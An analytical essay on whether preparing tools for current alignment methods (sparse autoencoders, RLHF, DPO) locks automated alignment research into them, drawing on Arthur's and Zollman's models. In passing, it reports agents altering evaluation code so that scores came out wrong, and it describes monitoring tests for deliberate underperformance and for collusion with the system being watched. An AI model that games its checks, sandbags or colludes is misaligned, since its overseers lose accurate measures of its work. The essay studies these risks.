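# Paradigm lock-in from preparing current alignment methods for automated scaling

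## What is being prepared, and what lock-in would mean

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model in a new way or examine its inner workings, then measure whether its behaviour or their understanding of it improved. AI agents, programs that use language models to write and run code on their own, can already do parts of this work. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, observes that most frontier AI companies openly plan to automate some of it. An automated alignment researcher would be an agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human direction.

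Several groups are now building the code, data and tests that such agents will need. They build them mostly around existing methods, because they can't write training code for a method that hasn't been invented. Paradigm lock-in is the worry that once automated researchers have excellent tools for extending today's methods, they and the people directing them may keep extending methods they ought to replace.

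### Today's methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. It starts from a language model that already writes fluent text. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer, adjusting it until the preferred answer usually scores higher. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because training without one tends to produce odd, badly written text that the reward model still scores highly.

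Preference optimisation gets to a similar place with fewer parts. Its best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability the starting model gave it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The quantity falls when the better answer's probability increases more, relative to its starting value, than the worse answer's does.

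A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model as it is. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to work out what happens inside a network. While a language model processes a word, each of its layers holds a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, the activations. A single number in that list rarely matches a single concept. The SAE is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the whole list $x$ as a sum of a few features:

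$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

The $d_i$ are directions that stay fixed after training, $b$ is a constant, and $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all the $f_i$ to zero for any one word. Researchers then read the passages in which a feature is active and try to name it. They hope to find, for example, that one feature tracks legal language and another tracks French text.

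### What people are preparing

A small project from 2025 had most of these components. In a comment under Hobbhahn's post, a researcher described mentoring a project on using AI agents to automate interpretability at SPAR, a mentorship programme for newcomers to AI safety. The work involved trying SAE variants and automatically benchmarking them with SAEBench. The commenter was almost certainly Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher. The programme for SPAR's demonstration day that May (SPAR, 2025) lists him as mentor of "Improving Interpretability with AIs", with five mentees. On his Effective Altruism Forum page, under the name jacquesthibs, he describes mentoring SPAR projects on automating interpretability and founding an organisation with Ronak Mehta, whom the comment names as a partner.

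The benchmark came from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which assembled eight evaluations, ran them on more than 200 SAEs, and released code that anyone can use to score their own. An agent can use this code to hill-climb on a fixed score. It changes something in the SAE, such as the function that determines when a feature switches on, trains the new version, runs the benchmark, keeps the change if the scores rise, and repeats the process.

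The project's findings are harder to establish. It probably led to *Automating AI safety* (2025), a July write-up that grew out of a SPAR project and includes a ready-made coding environment for designing SAEs. The write-up contains practical lessons but no SAEBench scores for new variants, and it is unclear whether the team published any elsewhere. The project is therefore weak evidence that agents can improve SAEs, but it is a useful example of preparing a current alignment method for automation.

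Any such effort starts with training code, which must do more than run correctly if agents are to use it. The *Automating AI safety* team found that coding agents made only small mistakes with PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, but seemed to misunderstand the whole design of niche interpretability packages. So the team had agents work through tasks, make mistakes, and record the lessons in guides, which will help later agents only as long as people use those packages.

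Preference datasets contain pairs of better and worse answers, which RLHF and DPO use to train models. Making them takes human labour, or at least a good deal of computing when another model judges the answers. Any technique that learns from comparisons can reuse them.

Benchmarks with automatic scores are another part of the preparation. Hobbhahn expects that researchers will have to choose among thousands of proposals from automated researchers with little time to understand each, so they will rely heavily on the metric. He wants a large set of metrics that resist gaming, including deliberate gaming by the AI system under test.

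A harness is the software, tools, rules and scoring within which an AI research agent works. The SAE environment in *Automating AI safety* is a simple case. It has scripts for the model, training and evaluation, laid out so that an agent can try a variant by editing a few lines. *Automating AI safety* recommends listing the files that the agent may change. It reports that agents sometimes altered evaluation code without being told to, often while fixing an ordinary error, which made the scores too high or too low.

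Finally, people are writing project proposals for agents to carry out. Hobbhahn suggests that in some fields researchers should spend a meaningful share of their time writing proposals instead of executing them. Thibodeau and Mehta's organisation, Coordinal Research, collected over 400 open questions in AI safety for its automated system. At the time, the system cost roughly $100 per question of reasonable size, excluding graphics processors.

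These assets differ in how much they depend on one technique. A method-bound asset, such as an SAE training script, loses its use if people drop its method. A method-neutral asset, such as a test model with a known hidden flaw, can be used to test any method meant to find that flaw. Preparation tends to favour method-bound assets, even if nobody intends it to. David Demitri Africa, writing on his website, lists five properties that make a research task likely to be automated sooner: output that is easy to check, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data for that type of work, and few separate fields to combine. He gives training an SAE on a specified layer as an example of well-specified technical work. Work on a method that does not exist yet has hardly any of these properties.

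### Paradigms and three levels of change

The word "paradigm" in this debate comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is a field's shared view of which questions matter, which methods are legitimate and what counts as a solution. Kuhn called research within such a view normal science and compared it to solving puzzles, because researchers assume that an answer exists and know roughly what it will look like. He saw value in this kind of research. Normal science goes deep because researchers do not keep rearguing the foundations, and their detailed work also turns up the anomalies that can eventually overturn a paradigm.

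Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, borrows the phrase for empirical alignment research, which he contrasts with conceptual research. Researchers disagree about whether alignment has a paradigm yet in Kuhn's full sense. The worry about lock-in applies either way, but it depends on which of three kinds of change automated researchers would fail to make.

*Tuning a method* keeps its basic mechanism and the way it is scored. Hobbhahn's examples from interpretability are swapping one SAE activation function for another and, a little harder, inventing a better way to label features. Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, shows how far tuning can go. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improve SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark he had helped build from artificial data, where the true features are known. Each SAE took about 20 minutes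 to train. The best earlier design had an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means that features fire exactly when they should. Claude raised the score to 0.95 in one night and to 0.97 after another day with some hints from Chanin. Its most inventive step was to build an algorithm from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of into the SAE's encoder. The result was still a network that rewrites activations as a few features, and nobody had changed how it was scored. It is unclear whether the gains carry over to real language models, because Chanin's checks with SAEBench gave mixed and noisy results.

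*Moving to another method family under the same score* means switching to a group of techniques that share a different mechanism. A laboratory does this if it replaces RLHF with a reward model by DPO but still judges the outcome by how often people prefer the new model's answers. The reward-model code becomes useless, while the preference data and the test carry over. A laboratory that tried to get good behaviour by filtering the model's pretraining data would lose the use of the preference data as well.

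*Replacing the question or the score* goes further. For RLHF, it would mean asking whether human preference is the right target at all, for instance on tasks where people cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one. For SAEs, the question of what to measure was open from the start. When Karvonen and colleagues announced their benchmark, they wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Chanin later audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics, and that even the most reliable one he tested does poorly at separating variants of the same SAE architecture. The loop in the SPAR project depends on its score to separate such variants, so an agent could run for weeks and mostly optimize for noise, which tuning would not fix.

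Hobbhahn's list runs from small variations through small improvements to new paradigms, and he expects new paradigms to be much harder to automate than typical research on AI capabilities. His example of a new paradigm is attribution-based parameter decomposition, which decomposes a network's weights, whereas an SAE decomposes its activations. This new mechanism is also hard to score, because SAEBench has nothing obvious to measure in a method without SAE features. To prepare, he recommends getting very clear about how to evaluate an entirely new approach to interpretability, which he thinks people have struggled with for about five years.

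A well-built harness treats the three kinds of change differently. It is designed for tuning. It may allow another method family if the evaluation code accepts the new method's output format. It forbids changing the score, because an agent that can edit its own test can pass it without doing the work. But the list of permitted files that prevents this cheating also prevents the agent from correcting a bad metric, so someone outside the loop has to correct it.

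### When persistence is lock-in

A field is locked into a method when three conditions all hold: an alternative is available, it would work better for the purpose at hand, and past investment in the current method is what keeps the field from switching. A field that keeps a method because it is the best one available is not locked in, however long it has used the method and however much money it has spent on it.

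SAEs show why each condition matters. In the comments on Chanin's post about his experiment, researchers recalled that interpretability teams had tried older dictionary-learning algorithms in 2024, and that nothing from that tradition seemed to have beaten SAEs. If they are right, staying with SAEs over those algorithms was simply a sound choice.

"Better for the purpose" is the condition that people skip most easily. On *SynthSAEBench*, a logistic-regression probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, reached an F1 score of 0.97, while the best SAE reached 0.88. But a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already labelled, and much of the point of an SAE is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to reconcile a series of negative results about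 SAEs with the positive ones, arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts and still be especially good at discovering unknown ones. A laboratory might well be locked in if it kept using SAEs to detect a known concept merely because its tools were built for them, but not if it used them to look for unknown concepts.

The causal condition is the hardest to establish. A rough test is to ask what a team with equal skill and money, but no existing code, data or benchmarks, would choose today. If it would choose the incumbent method, past investment is not what keeps the method in use. If it would choose the alternative, the established team is locked in, even if staying is sensible for that team because rebuilding everything would cost more than the better method is worth to it. The harm from lock-in depends on how much better the alternative is.

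Other causes can produce the same symptom. Chanin noticed that Claude tended to keep building on the first ideas that worked, and needed nudging to try something very different. He suspected that reading the record of its earlier attempts was biasing it. That is a habit of the agent, and hiding the record might fix it without anyone giving up any tools.

The requirement that an alternative exist also excludes a concern of many people who worry about lock-in, that a better method will never be found because all the automated researchers are working on other things. Strictly, this is a failure of search, since there is no alternative yet to keep out. It may be the more serious problem for alignment, and it requires different evidence. People passing over a known rival is evidence of lock-in, while the sign of a narrowed search, if there is one, is a fall in idea diversity, meaning how widely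 proposals spread over topics or method families.

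## The arguments for preparing current methods now, and the objections

Nobody seems to have set out the whole worry about lock-in in alignment research as a single argument. A comment under Hobbhahn's post comes closest. It warns that people who automate empirical alignment research very successfully, without also automating its theoretical and philosophical foundations, will probably set off recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever more capable successors) with no framework that could hold up for a superintelligence. The commenter thinks automated interpretability is especially likely to cause this. But the comment is about the order in which people automate things, and it leaves out the step where existing tools keep a field from switching. To get all the way to lock-in, one needs four claims:

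1. Prepared code, data and benchmarks make some alignment work much cheaper than the rest.
2. Automated researchers, and the people who direct them, favour work that is cheap and easy to score.
3. Progress on that work raises the cost of leaving its methods.
4. Better approaches therefore go untried, or stay unused after someone has tried them.

Supporters of preparing current methods themselves claim that preparation makes those methods easier to use. Carlsmith observes that AIs are generally a lot better at tasks where people try hard to make them good, for instance by building the right scaffolds and interfaces. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that human alignment researchers drift towards easy work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe agents that optimise against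 metrics humans have chosen. The claim that a paradigm is hard to leave comes from Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, who writes about science in general. The conclusion that preparation leads to lock-in is an inference from these claims, and it fails if opposing pressures are strong enough.

### The case for preparing now

Hobbhahn's case for preparing now is mostly about time. He finds it plausible that a period of between three months and three years will largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly. During that period, he wants developers to use each AI system to make the next one safer, starting on the day it becomes available. Better AI will not speed up all of the necessary work equally. Improving hardware and physical security can take months or years, as can changing how an organisation behaves. A safety method that needs a large training run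 will also compete with the rest of the company for compute, so somebody has to secure that compute beforehand. In the comments, a researcher who was building tools for this kind of safety work guessed that the infrastructure alone could take over two years.

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas and tests them. He pictures research automation advancing in stages, from AIs that can handle a well-scoped 30-minute project but have mostly useless ideas of their own, to AIs that can handle projects of four hours and then eight, and eventually to AIs that can do months of work with ideas as good as a top researcher's. In April 2025, he thought that many safety pipelines were ready for automation but was much more sceptical about automating research.

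His example is a pipeline for monitoring, where one AI watches another for bad behaviour. Before a new model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether it deliberately underperforms and whether it would collude with the system it is supposed to watch. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and plugs it into existing procedures. The pipeline would improve on the day a better model is swapped in, as a coding assistant does.

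Pipelines and research automation carry different risks of lock-in. A pipeline fixes its procedure on purpose. This does little harm in the monitoring example, since the same tests apply however the new model was trained. It matters more in interpretability, where, according to Hobbhahn, researchers often work out a hard conceptual question and then quickly automate the repetitive parts, such as labelling features. If the conceptual answer was wrong, the pipeline will quickly produce wrong labels. Research automation could in principle replace the method, but he doubted AI could do that yet.

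He also asks what safety method could turn $1 billion of compute into predictable increases in safety. To find such methods, he suggests funding small organisations with about $2.5 million each, of which $400,000 would pay for a series of runs that each cost twice as much as the one before. If the results improve predictably with spending, the funder pays for larger runs. If not, the organisation shuts down or tries again. Agreeing on this stopping rule in advance is a decent protection against sunk costs. But the test favours methods that already have a scaling curve, and Hobbhahn himself expects some useful safety methods to come from clever insights that don't scale. A new family of methods will usually look like it doesn't scale at first, even if it does.

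Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. An AI might be capable of excellent alignment research and still not do any, because nobody collected the data or did the tedious setup work. He considers this a serious way to fail. He also concedes that people might start too early and put effort into something that would have been far more efficient after "another notch of capability improvement". Waiting would also let people learn more about which methods deserve the tools. According to Hobbhahn, though, waiting means less progress now and a less safe successor, because its developers would lack safety advances they could otherwise have used.

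### Whether capable AI will discard what it inherits

Hobbhahn expects that AIs as good at safety research as top humans will make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He says they will have "bitter-lessoned" it, a reference to "The Bitter Lesson," an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton on how general methods with more computation keep beating methods that encode human knowledge. This seems to fully answer the worry about lock-in, because if a future system replaces today's SAE code with something better, nobody is locked into SAEs.

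That answer is much weaker than it looks, partly because the preparation is meant for the months or years before such systems exist. During that time, weaker agents will use the tools available, and their results will influence how developers train the next model. An early choice can therefore still affect a model through its training long after someone has deleted the code.

The bigger problem is that an AI able to replace its tools must also be allowed to. Under a harness that guards against cheating, it can discard the training code but not the metric. So the better a laboratory follows Hobbhahn's advice to make metrics hard to game, the less his expectation protects it if it has picked the wrong metric.

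Letting agents replace the metric isn't obviously better. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose new paradigms and metrics at a later stage of automation, and they think those metrics are more likely than human ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot. Later research that optimises for such a metric would inherit its flaws. A laboratory that replaced a flawed human metric could therefore get stuck with a flawed AI-designed one that fewer people understand.

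*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers a little evidence on how much current agents depend on human input. Agents developed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, and Anthropic's summary reports that giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their performance. That is mildly reassuring about how much they depend on people for ideas. But people still chose the failures and benchmarks, so the experiment does not show what agents would do with a flawed benchmark.

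Hobbhahn's expectation seems right for code, and probably for whole method families where agents are free to choose their approach. It doesn't help much when the question or the score needs replacing.

### Starting with research that is easy to check

Carlsmith gives a reason to begin with roughly the kind of work that current tools serve. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether an interpretation fits the data, but further experiments and mathematics keep correcting their judgement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the far future, people can't rely on experiments or mathematics when they need to evaluate the work. Relativity counts as normal science, although it was a major conceptual breakthrough,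 because people could test its predictions.

Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be comparatively easy to automate, because humans have a good record of evaluating normal science, and experiments on AI models are unusually fast and give researchers unusually full access to what they study. A huge supply of this research could then improve the methods for evaluating other kinds of research. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice. Techniques that pass such tests could help humans judge conceptual alignment research by AIs, which they need to be able to do in order to automate it.

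A lot depends on how far the first stage can get without conceptual breakthroughs. Its goal is an AI workforce that does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that reaching this goal mainly takes much more empirical research of the broad kind people already do, and requires no major advances that people can't test. For superintelligence itself, he assumes much more conceptual work is necessary.

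Carlsmith's argument favours evidence from tests that people can run. It supports today's methods, such as SAEs and RLHF, only to the extent that they are what people currently know how to test. He wants automated researchers to try approaches that humans have not thought of, as long as people can test them once someone proposes them. A laboratory could accept everything he says and still spend its whole preparation budget on method-neutral assets.

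A commenter on the essay objected that normal science already depends heavily on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release, and found one measurement of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. A researcher who only updated on experiments would repeat both, get the same numbers, and perhaps conclude that biology is messy. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment rested on an unstated false assumption and did not measure reabsorption at all, a possibility someone has to think of before anyone can check it.

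Carlsmith replied that this is conceptual thinking, which is common in normal science, and not conceptual research in his sense. If an AI suggested that neurotransmitters leave the gap between cells faster than cells reabsorb them, people could probably test that. Companies also have a strong incentive to make AIs good at this kind of thinking, because customers want AIs that are good at biology.

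Chanin's audit of the SAE benchmarks is consistent with both positions. He could check the metrics with ordinary experiments, as Carlsmith would predict, but an agent trying only to raise the scores would have had no reason to check them.

The commenter's next point, probably the best in the exchange, was that if an AI says a paper is missing a particular idea, people can usually check, but if it says the paper looks fine, they can't verify that nothing is missing. The problem is worse for a whole research programme, where the missing idea may be a family of methods that no agent proposed. Bowkis and colleagues count judging whether a body of research is broad enough as a hard-to-supervise task, meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

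Carlsmith answered that capabilities research has the same difficulty, since nobody can verify that an AI has suggested the best possible network architecture. That's true, and the commenter roughly agreed. But a company that overlooks a better architecture will tend to find out when a competitor releases a better model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe equivalent, because developers could discover only after deploying a misaligned system that their assessment was too optimistic. Overlooked approaches are therefore likely to stay overlooked for longer in alignment than in capabilities research. This doesn't defeat Carlsmith's plan, which relies only partly on comparisons with normal science.

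### Whether researchers follow the easy work

Wentworth explains the field's direction as a selection effect. He imagines two new researchers who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people would use to check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets toy results, feels that he is making progress, and continues, and funders keep funding him. It is easy to see that Bob is producing something but very hard to measure whether his work matters for humanity's survival. If this happens across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems, regardless of how valuable those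 problems are.

He also thinks that researchers who glimpse the hard part of a problem and see nowhere to start reflexively turn back to something easier, then find a justification. One justification he lists is that easier work will help with near-term AIs, which will hopefully solve the harder problems. That is very close to the plan to automate alignment research.

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and he admits that his selection model is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. A critical reviewer replies under his post that much of what he complains about is "correct prioritization by tractability". The reviewer adds that he is holding alignment to an unusually high standard, since most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway.

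That reply is a fairly convincing defence of how people have chosen problems so far, since any sensible researcher prefers a problem on which progress is possible. But anyone who makes it concedes that researchers follow tractability, the only claim of Wentworth's that the lock-in argument depends on. Once people start building tools for agents, a problem's tractability depends partly on which tools they built. If agents make rapid progress on SAEs because SAEs have a benchmark and a clean training script, that progress is weak evidence that SAEs deserve the effort.

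Agents might also be less subject to selection than people are. An automated researcher has no career to protect and won't move into governance after three discouraging months. A laboratory could leave a hundred copies working on eliciting latent knowledge for a year. But a manager would have to keep paying for a year without results, so managers would do the selecting instead of researchers. The agents' own preferences matter less in the early automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because humans set the targets and the overall research directions.

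Nate Soares, another critic of the field, makes the related claim that alignment researchers' efforts do not accumulate into a solution. If he is right, automated labour could produce many results within existing families of methods without much progress towards solving alignment. A natural reply is that most productive work in most fields goes into small subproblems, and that people often fail to recognise when someone has already solved the central one. Many researchers were slow to see this about deep learning. It can therefore be reasonable to bet on a paradigm that isn't obviously sufficient.

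### Whether progress makes leaving more expensive

Mabrok compares science to an optimisation procedure that always takes the best small step available. Science can then settle on a framework that no small step improves, even when a much better one exists further away. He worries that AI will make such frameworks harder to leave. If people mostly use AI to speed up work within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive, and anyone who abandons one gives up more.

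Suppose a laboratory team gets one useful result a month from its current method. If it spends three months building tools for a different method, it loses three results. If agents raise its output to thirty results a month, it loses ninety in the same three months. But agents can also build tools, and if they cut that work to three days, the team loses about three results, as it did without agents.

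The claim that progress makes the old method harder to leave is true only if AI speeds up work on that method more than it speeds up the move to a new one. That seems likely at first, because people have prepared harnesses, guides and benchmarks only for the old method, but less likely as agents get better at unfamiliar code. Formal models of technology choice give more exact conditions. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post on how to tell whether automated alignment will fail, warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if things suddenly went wrong. A laboratory that discovers the problem late may therefore not have time to switch methods.

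Mabrok offers no measurements to support his worry or his claim that the overwhelming majority of AI-for-science research reinforces existing paradigms. He also gives five reasons why AI might help science escape them. First, AI systems learn from text that describes abandoned approaches as well as successful ones, so they could match a forgotten method to a current problem. Second, the same text records where current theories fail. Third, AI systems have no career invested in the old method and do not need a grant committee's approval. Fourth, they can manipulate formal structures without the meanings that people attach to them. Fifth, they could develop alternative histories of a science from different starting points.

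Alignment research already has a small example of the point about forgotten methods. Claude built a 2010 algorithm into Chanin's SAEs, though this extended the current method and did not replace it. The claim that AI escapes human habits is more doubtful, because agents can have habits of their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect different agents to produce more similar work than different people do, because the agents share weights and training data.

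Some obstacles to leaving an established paradigm have little to do with coding speed. Mabrok points out that reviewers trained in an old formalism judge proposals for a new one, and that funders want preliminary results, which established methods can supply much more easily. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more broadly that structural barriers are the main bottleneck and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up along with AI capabilities, from which some researchers and forecasters infer that most alignment work will occur in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

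If that is right, it strengthens Hobbhahn's case for starting early but changes what to prepare. A laboratory would need people who can judge an unfamiliar method, and a way to move compute to it, more than another SAE harness. Anthropic's work on ten alignment failures is the obvious counterexample, because more and better research labour clearly helped there. The best methods from its agents beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* limits its results to tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and cautions that its participants may not represent the strongest researchers. Capable agents seem to be enough when people already agree on what to measure. The position paper's claim is most plausible when they don't agree, or when a laboratory has to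 stop using a score that its agents are still improving.

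## Models of when early investment fixes a choice

Economists worked out a more exact version of Mabrok's worry in the 1980s. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when two new technologies compete and each one improves as more people adopt it. The idea was unorthodox, and the revised version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), took six years and 14 rewrites to appear, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper. Economists usually cite the 1989 version.

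### Arthur's two technologies

Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Half are R types, who prefer A when nobody has adopted anything yet. The other half are S types, who prefer B. What an adopter gets depends on this natural preference and on how many earlier adopters chose the same technology, written $n_A$ and $n_B$:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
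|---|---|---|
| R type | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S type | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $a_R$ is larger than $b_R$, and $b_S$ is larger than $a_S$. $r$ and $s$ measure how much each past adoption adds. When they are positive, the technologies have increasing returns. Arthur expects this mainly because people learn by using a technology, and later versions include what they learned. In alignment research, the equivalent would be the training code, guides and benchmark results that each project leaves for the next one. Each new project counts as one arrival, so it hardly matters that a real team can choose again for its next project.

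An S type chooses A, against its natural preference, when $a_S + s\,n_A$ exceeds $b_S + s\,n_B$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

The left side is A's lead. The right side is the strength of the S types' preference for B, divided by the value that each past adoption adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, calls this threshold a point of no return. R types already choose A, so once S types do too, every new arrival adds to A's lead. B wins in the same way if its lead exceeds $(a_R - b_R)/r$.

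Suppose, for illustration, that each type values its favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and that each past adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. S types switch to A once it leads by more than 4 adopters, so a lead of 5 fixes the choice. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, and it will eventually reach 5 in one direction or the other. From a level start, each technology wins half the time. But if A starts three adopters ahead, perhaps because somebody released good code for it first, it wins 80% of the time, even though A itself is no better.

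With constant returns, $r$ and $s$ are zero. R types always choose A and S types always choose B, because a lead adds nothing to either technology's payoff. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the total number of adopters, so each technology's share approaches half regardless of early luck. Some technologies get worse as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Adopters then move to whichever technology is behind, so neither can take over.

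Nobody is necessarily worse off in the example with two types of adopter, since neither technology is better overall. The potential for harm is clearer in a simpler case that Arthur also considers, where all adopters are alike. Suppose A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 9 and gains 1. Each adopter chooses the technology that is worth more at the time, so the first chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next. After 20 adoptions A is worth 12. If all 20 adopters had chosen B, it would be worth 29.

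The usual test for lock-in is to ask what a team with no existing code would choose. This test can miss this kind of harm, because a team that compared only the starting values would choose A again. The team would have to consider what value B could reach after as much work as A has received.

Automated researchers may be closer to this simpler case than to the two-type case. Copies of one model probably have similar preferences, so there may be no S types to keep B in use while the outcome is still open. The method with the higher initial return then always wins, and preparation can determine which method that is. A laboratory that has spent a year building tools only for SAEs may have made the choice before any agent starts work.

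Correcting such a choice later is expensive. After 20 adoptions in the example, the next adopter would need an offer of more than 3 points to choose B, and that figure rises with each further adoption of A. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one. A government that knows which technology it wants does best to favour it at the outset. If it doesn't know, it could pay for exploration of promising but unpopular paths, though Arthur points out that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs too.

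Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from use level off. In the example with two types, S types give up 2 points when they choose A. If past adoptions could never add more than 1.5 points, no S type would choose A. Lock-in to SAEs therefore depends largely on whether the fiftieth SAE project still makes the fifty-first much easier. For training code, the gains probably level off quickly, because another user adds little to a script that already works. They may last longer for benchmarks, since each published score gives later researchers another result to compare theirs with.

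Arthur (1989) adds that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. For example, a researcher who expects everyone to report SAEBench scores next year has a reason to build something that SAEBench can score, even if few people use the benchmark now.

Arthur left it to others to establish whether his model describes real economies, and economists still dispute the best-known historical examples. The model also assumes that adopters know what each technology will give them. This fits research badly, because researchers usually have to try a method to find out how good it is.

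### Scientists who stop testing the better method

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, built models of this problem in 2007 and 2010. A group of scientists can use either of two methods, and one succeeds slightly more often. In the 2010 model, each scientist starts with a random estimate of how often the methods succeed. Every round then has the same steps:

1. Each scientist picks the method that currently looks better to them.
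2. They try it many times and count the successes.
3. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
4. They update their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The scientists learn about a method only when somebody uses it, so if an unlucky run of results makes everyone drop the better method, nobody produces the evidence that could bring them back to it.

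Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist sees only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse method. A misleading result reaches everyone in a fully connected group at once, whereas scientists further away in a ring haven't seen it and keep using the better method. Their good results can eventually lead the others to return to it.

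In his simulations, the better method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%, and each scientist made 1,000 attempts per round. Chance typically moves a scientist's success rate in a round by about 1.6 percentage points, 16 times the real difference between the methods, so scientists using the better method succeed less than 50% of the time in nearly half of their rounds.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied these numbers, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. They first kept the group at ten scientists with 1,000 attempts each and raised the better method's success rate. At 51%, the ring found the better method less than two percentage points more often than the fully connected group did. At 52.5% and above, there was no difference. Larger groups did well however they communicated. With 100 scientists and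 Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better method and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the fully connected group needed 20.

Sharing less helps mainly when there are few scientists, each collects little data per round, and the methods are almost equally good. Even then it is an odd remedy, because it withholds data from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest having some scientists keep testing the method that looks worse, or requiring more evidence before anyone abandons a method. Both approaches still let everyone use all the data. They also examined a related model in which scientists deliberately try the less promising method some of the time. The ring performed better than the fully connected group when scientists did this 5% of the time, but worse when they did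 it 35% of the time.

Rosenstock and colleagues say their results should somewhat lower confidence that the effect regularly occurs in real research communities. That seems right, and Zollman has largely accepted their point about difficulty. His review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), cites their paper for the claim that the value of diverse behaviour depends critically on how hard the problem is. He adds that in several experiments with human groups, limiting information sometimes improved the group's search by making people try more varied things.

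Those experiments mostly used a different kind of problem, which may resemble the search for alignment methods more closely. It has hundreds or thousands of options, arranged as a landscape where height represents quality. If the landscape is smooth, hill-climbing finds the highest peak. If it is rugged, hill-climbing can get stuck on a minor peak, and a group does better when its members search in different places. Small changes to an SAE are probably like steps up one hill, while a different family of methods may be on another. The first versions of those methods may well score worse than a polished SAE.

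Zollman also explains why researchers may not explore enough different options on their own. Exploration is a public good, because whoever tries a possibly inferior option risks a worse result, while the whole group benefits from what they learn. Keeping researchers apart or making them stubborn preserves diversity, but it delays agreement and can leave a community polarised. In the 2010 model, when both were done at once, many groups still had not reached agreement after 10,000 rounds.

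### Agents that share one forum

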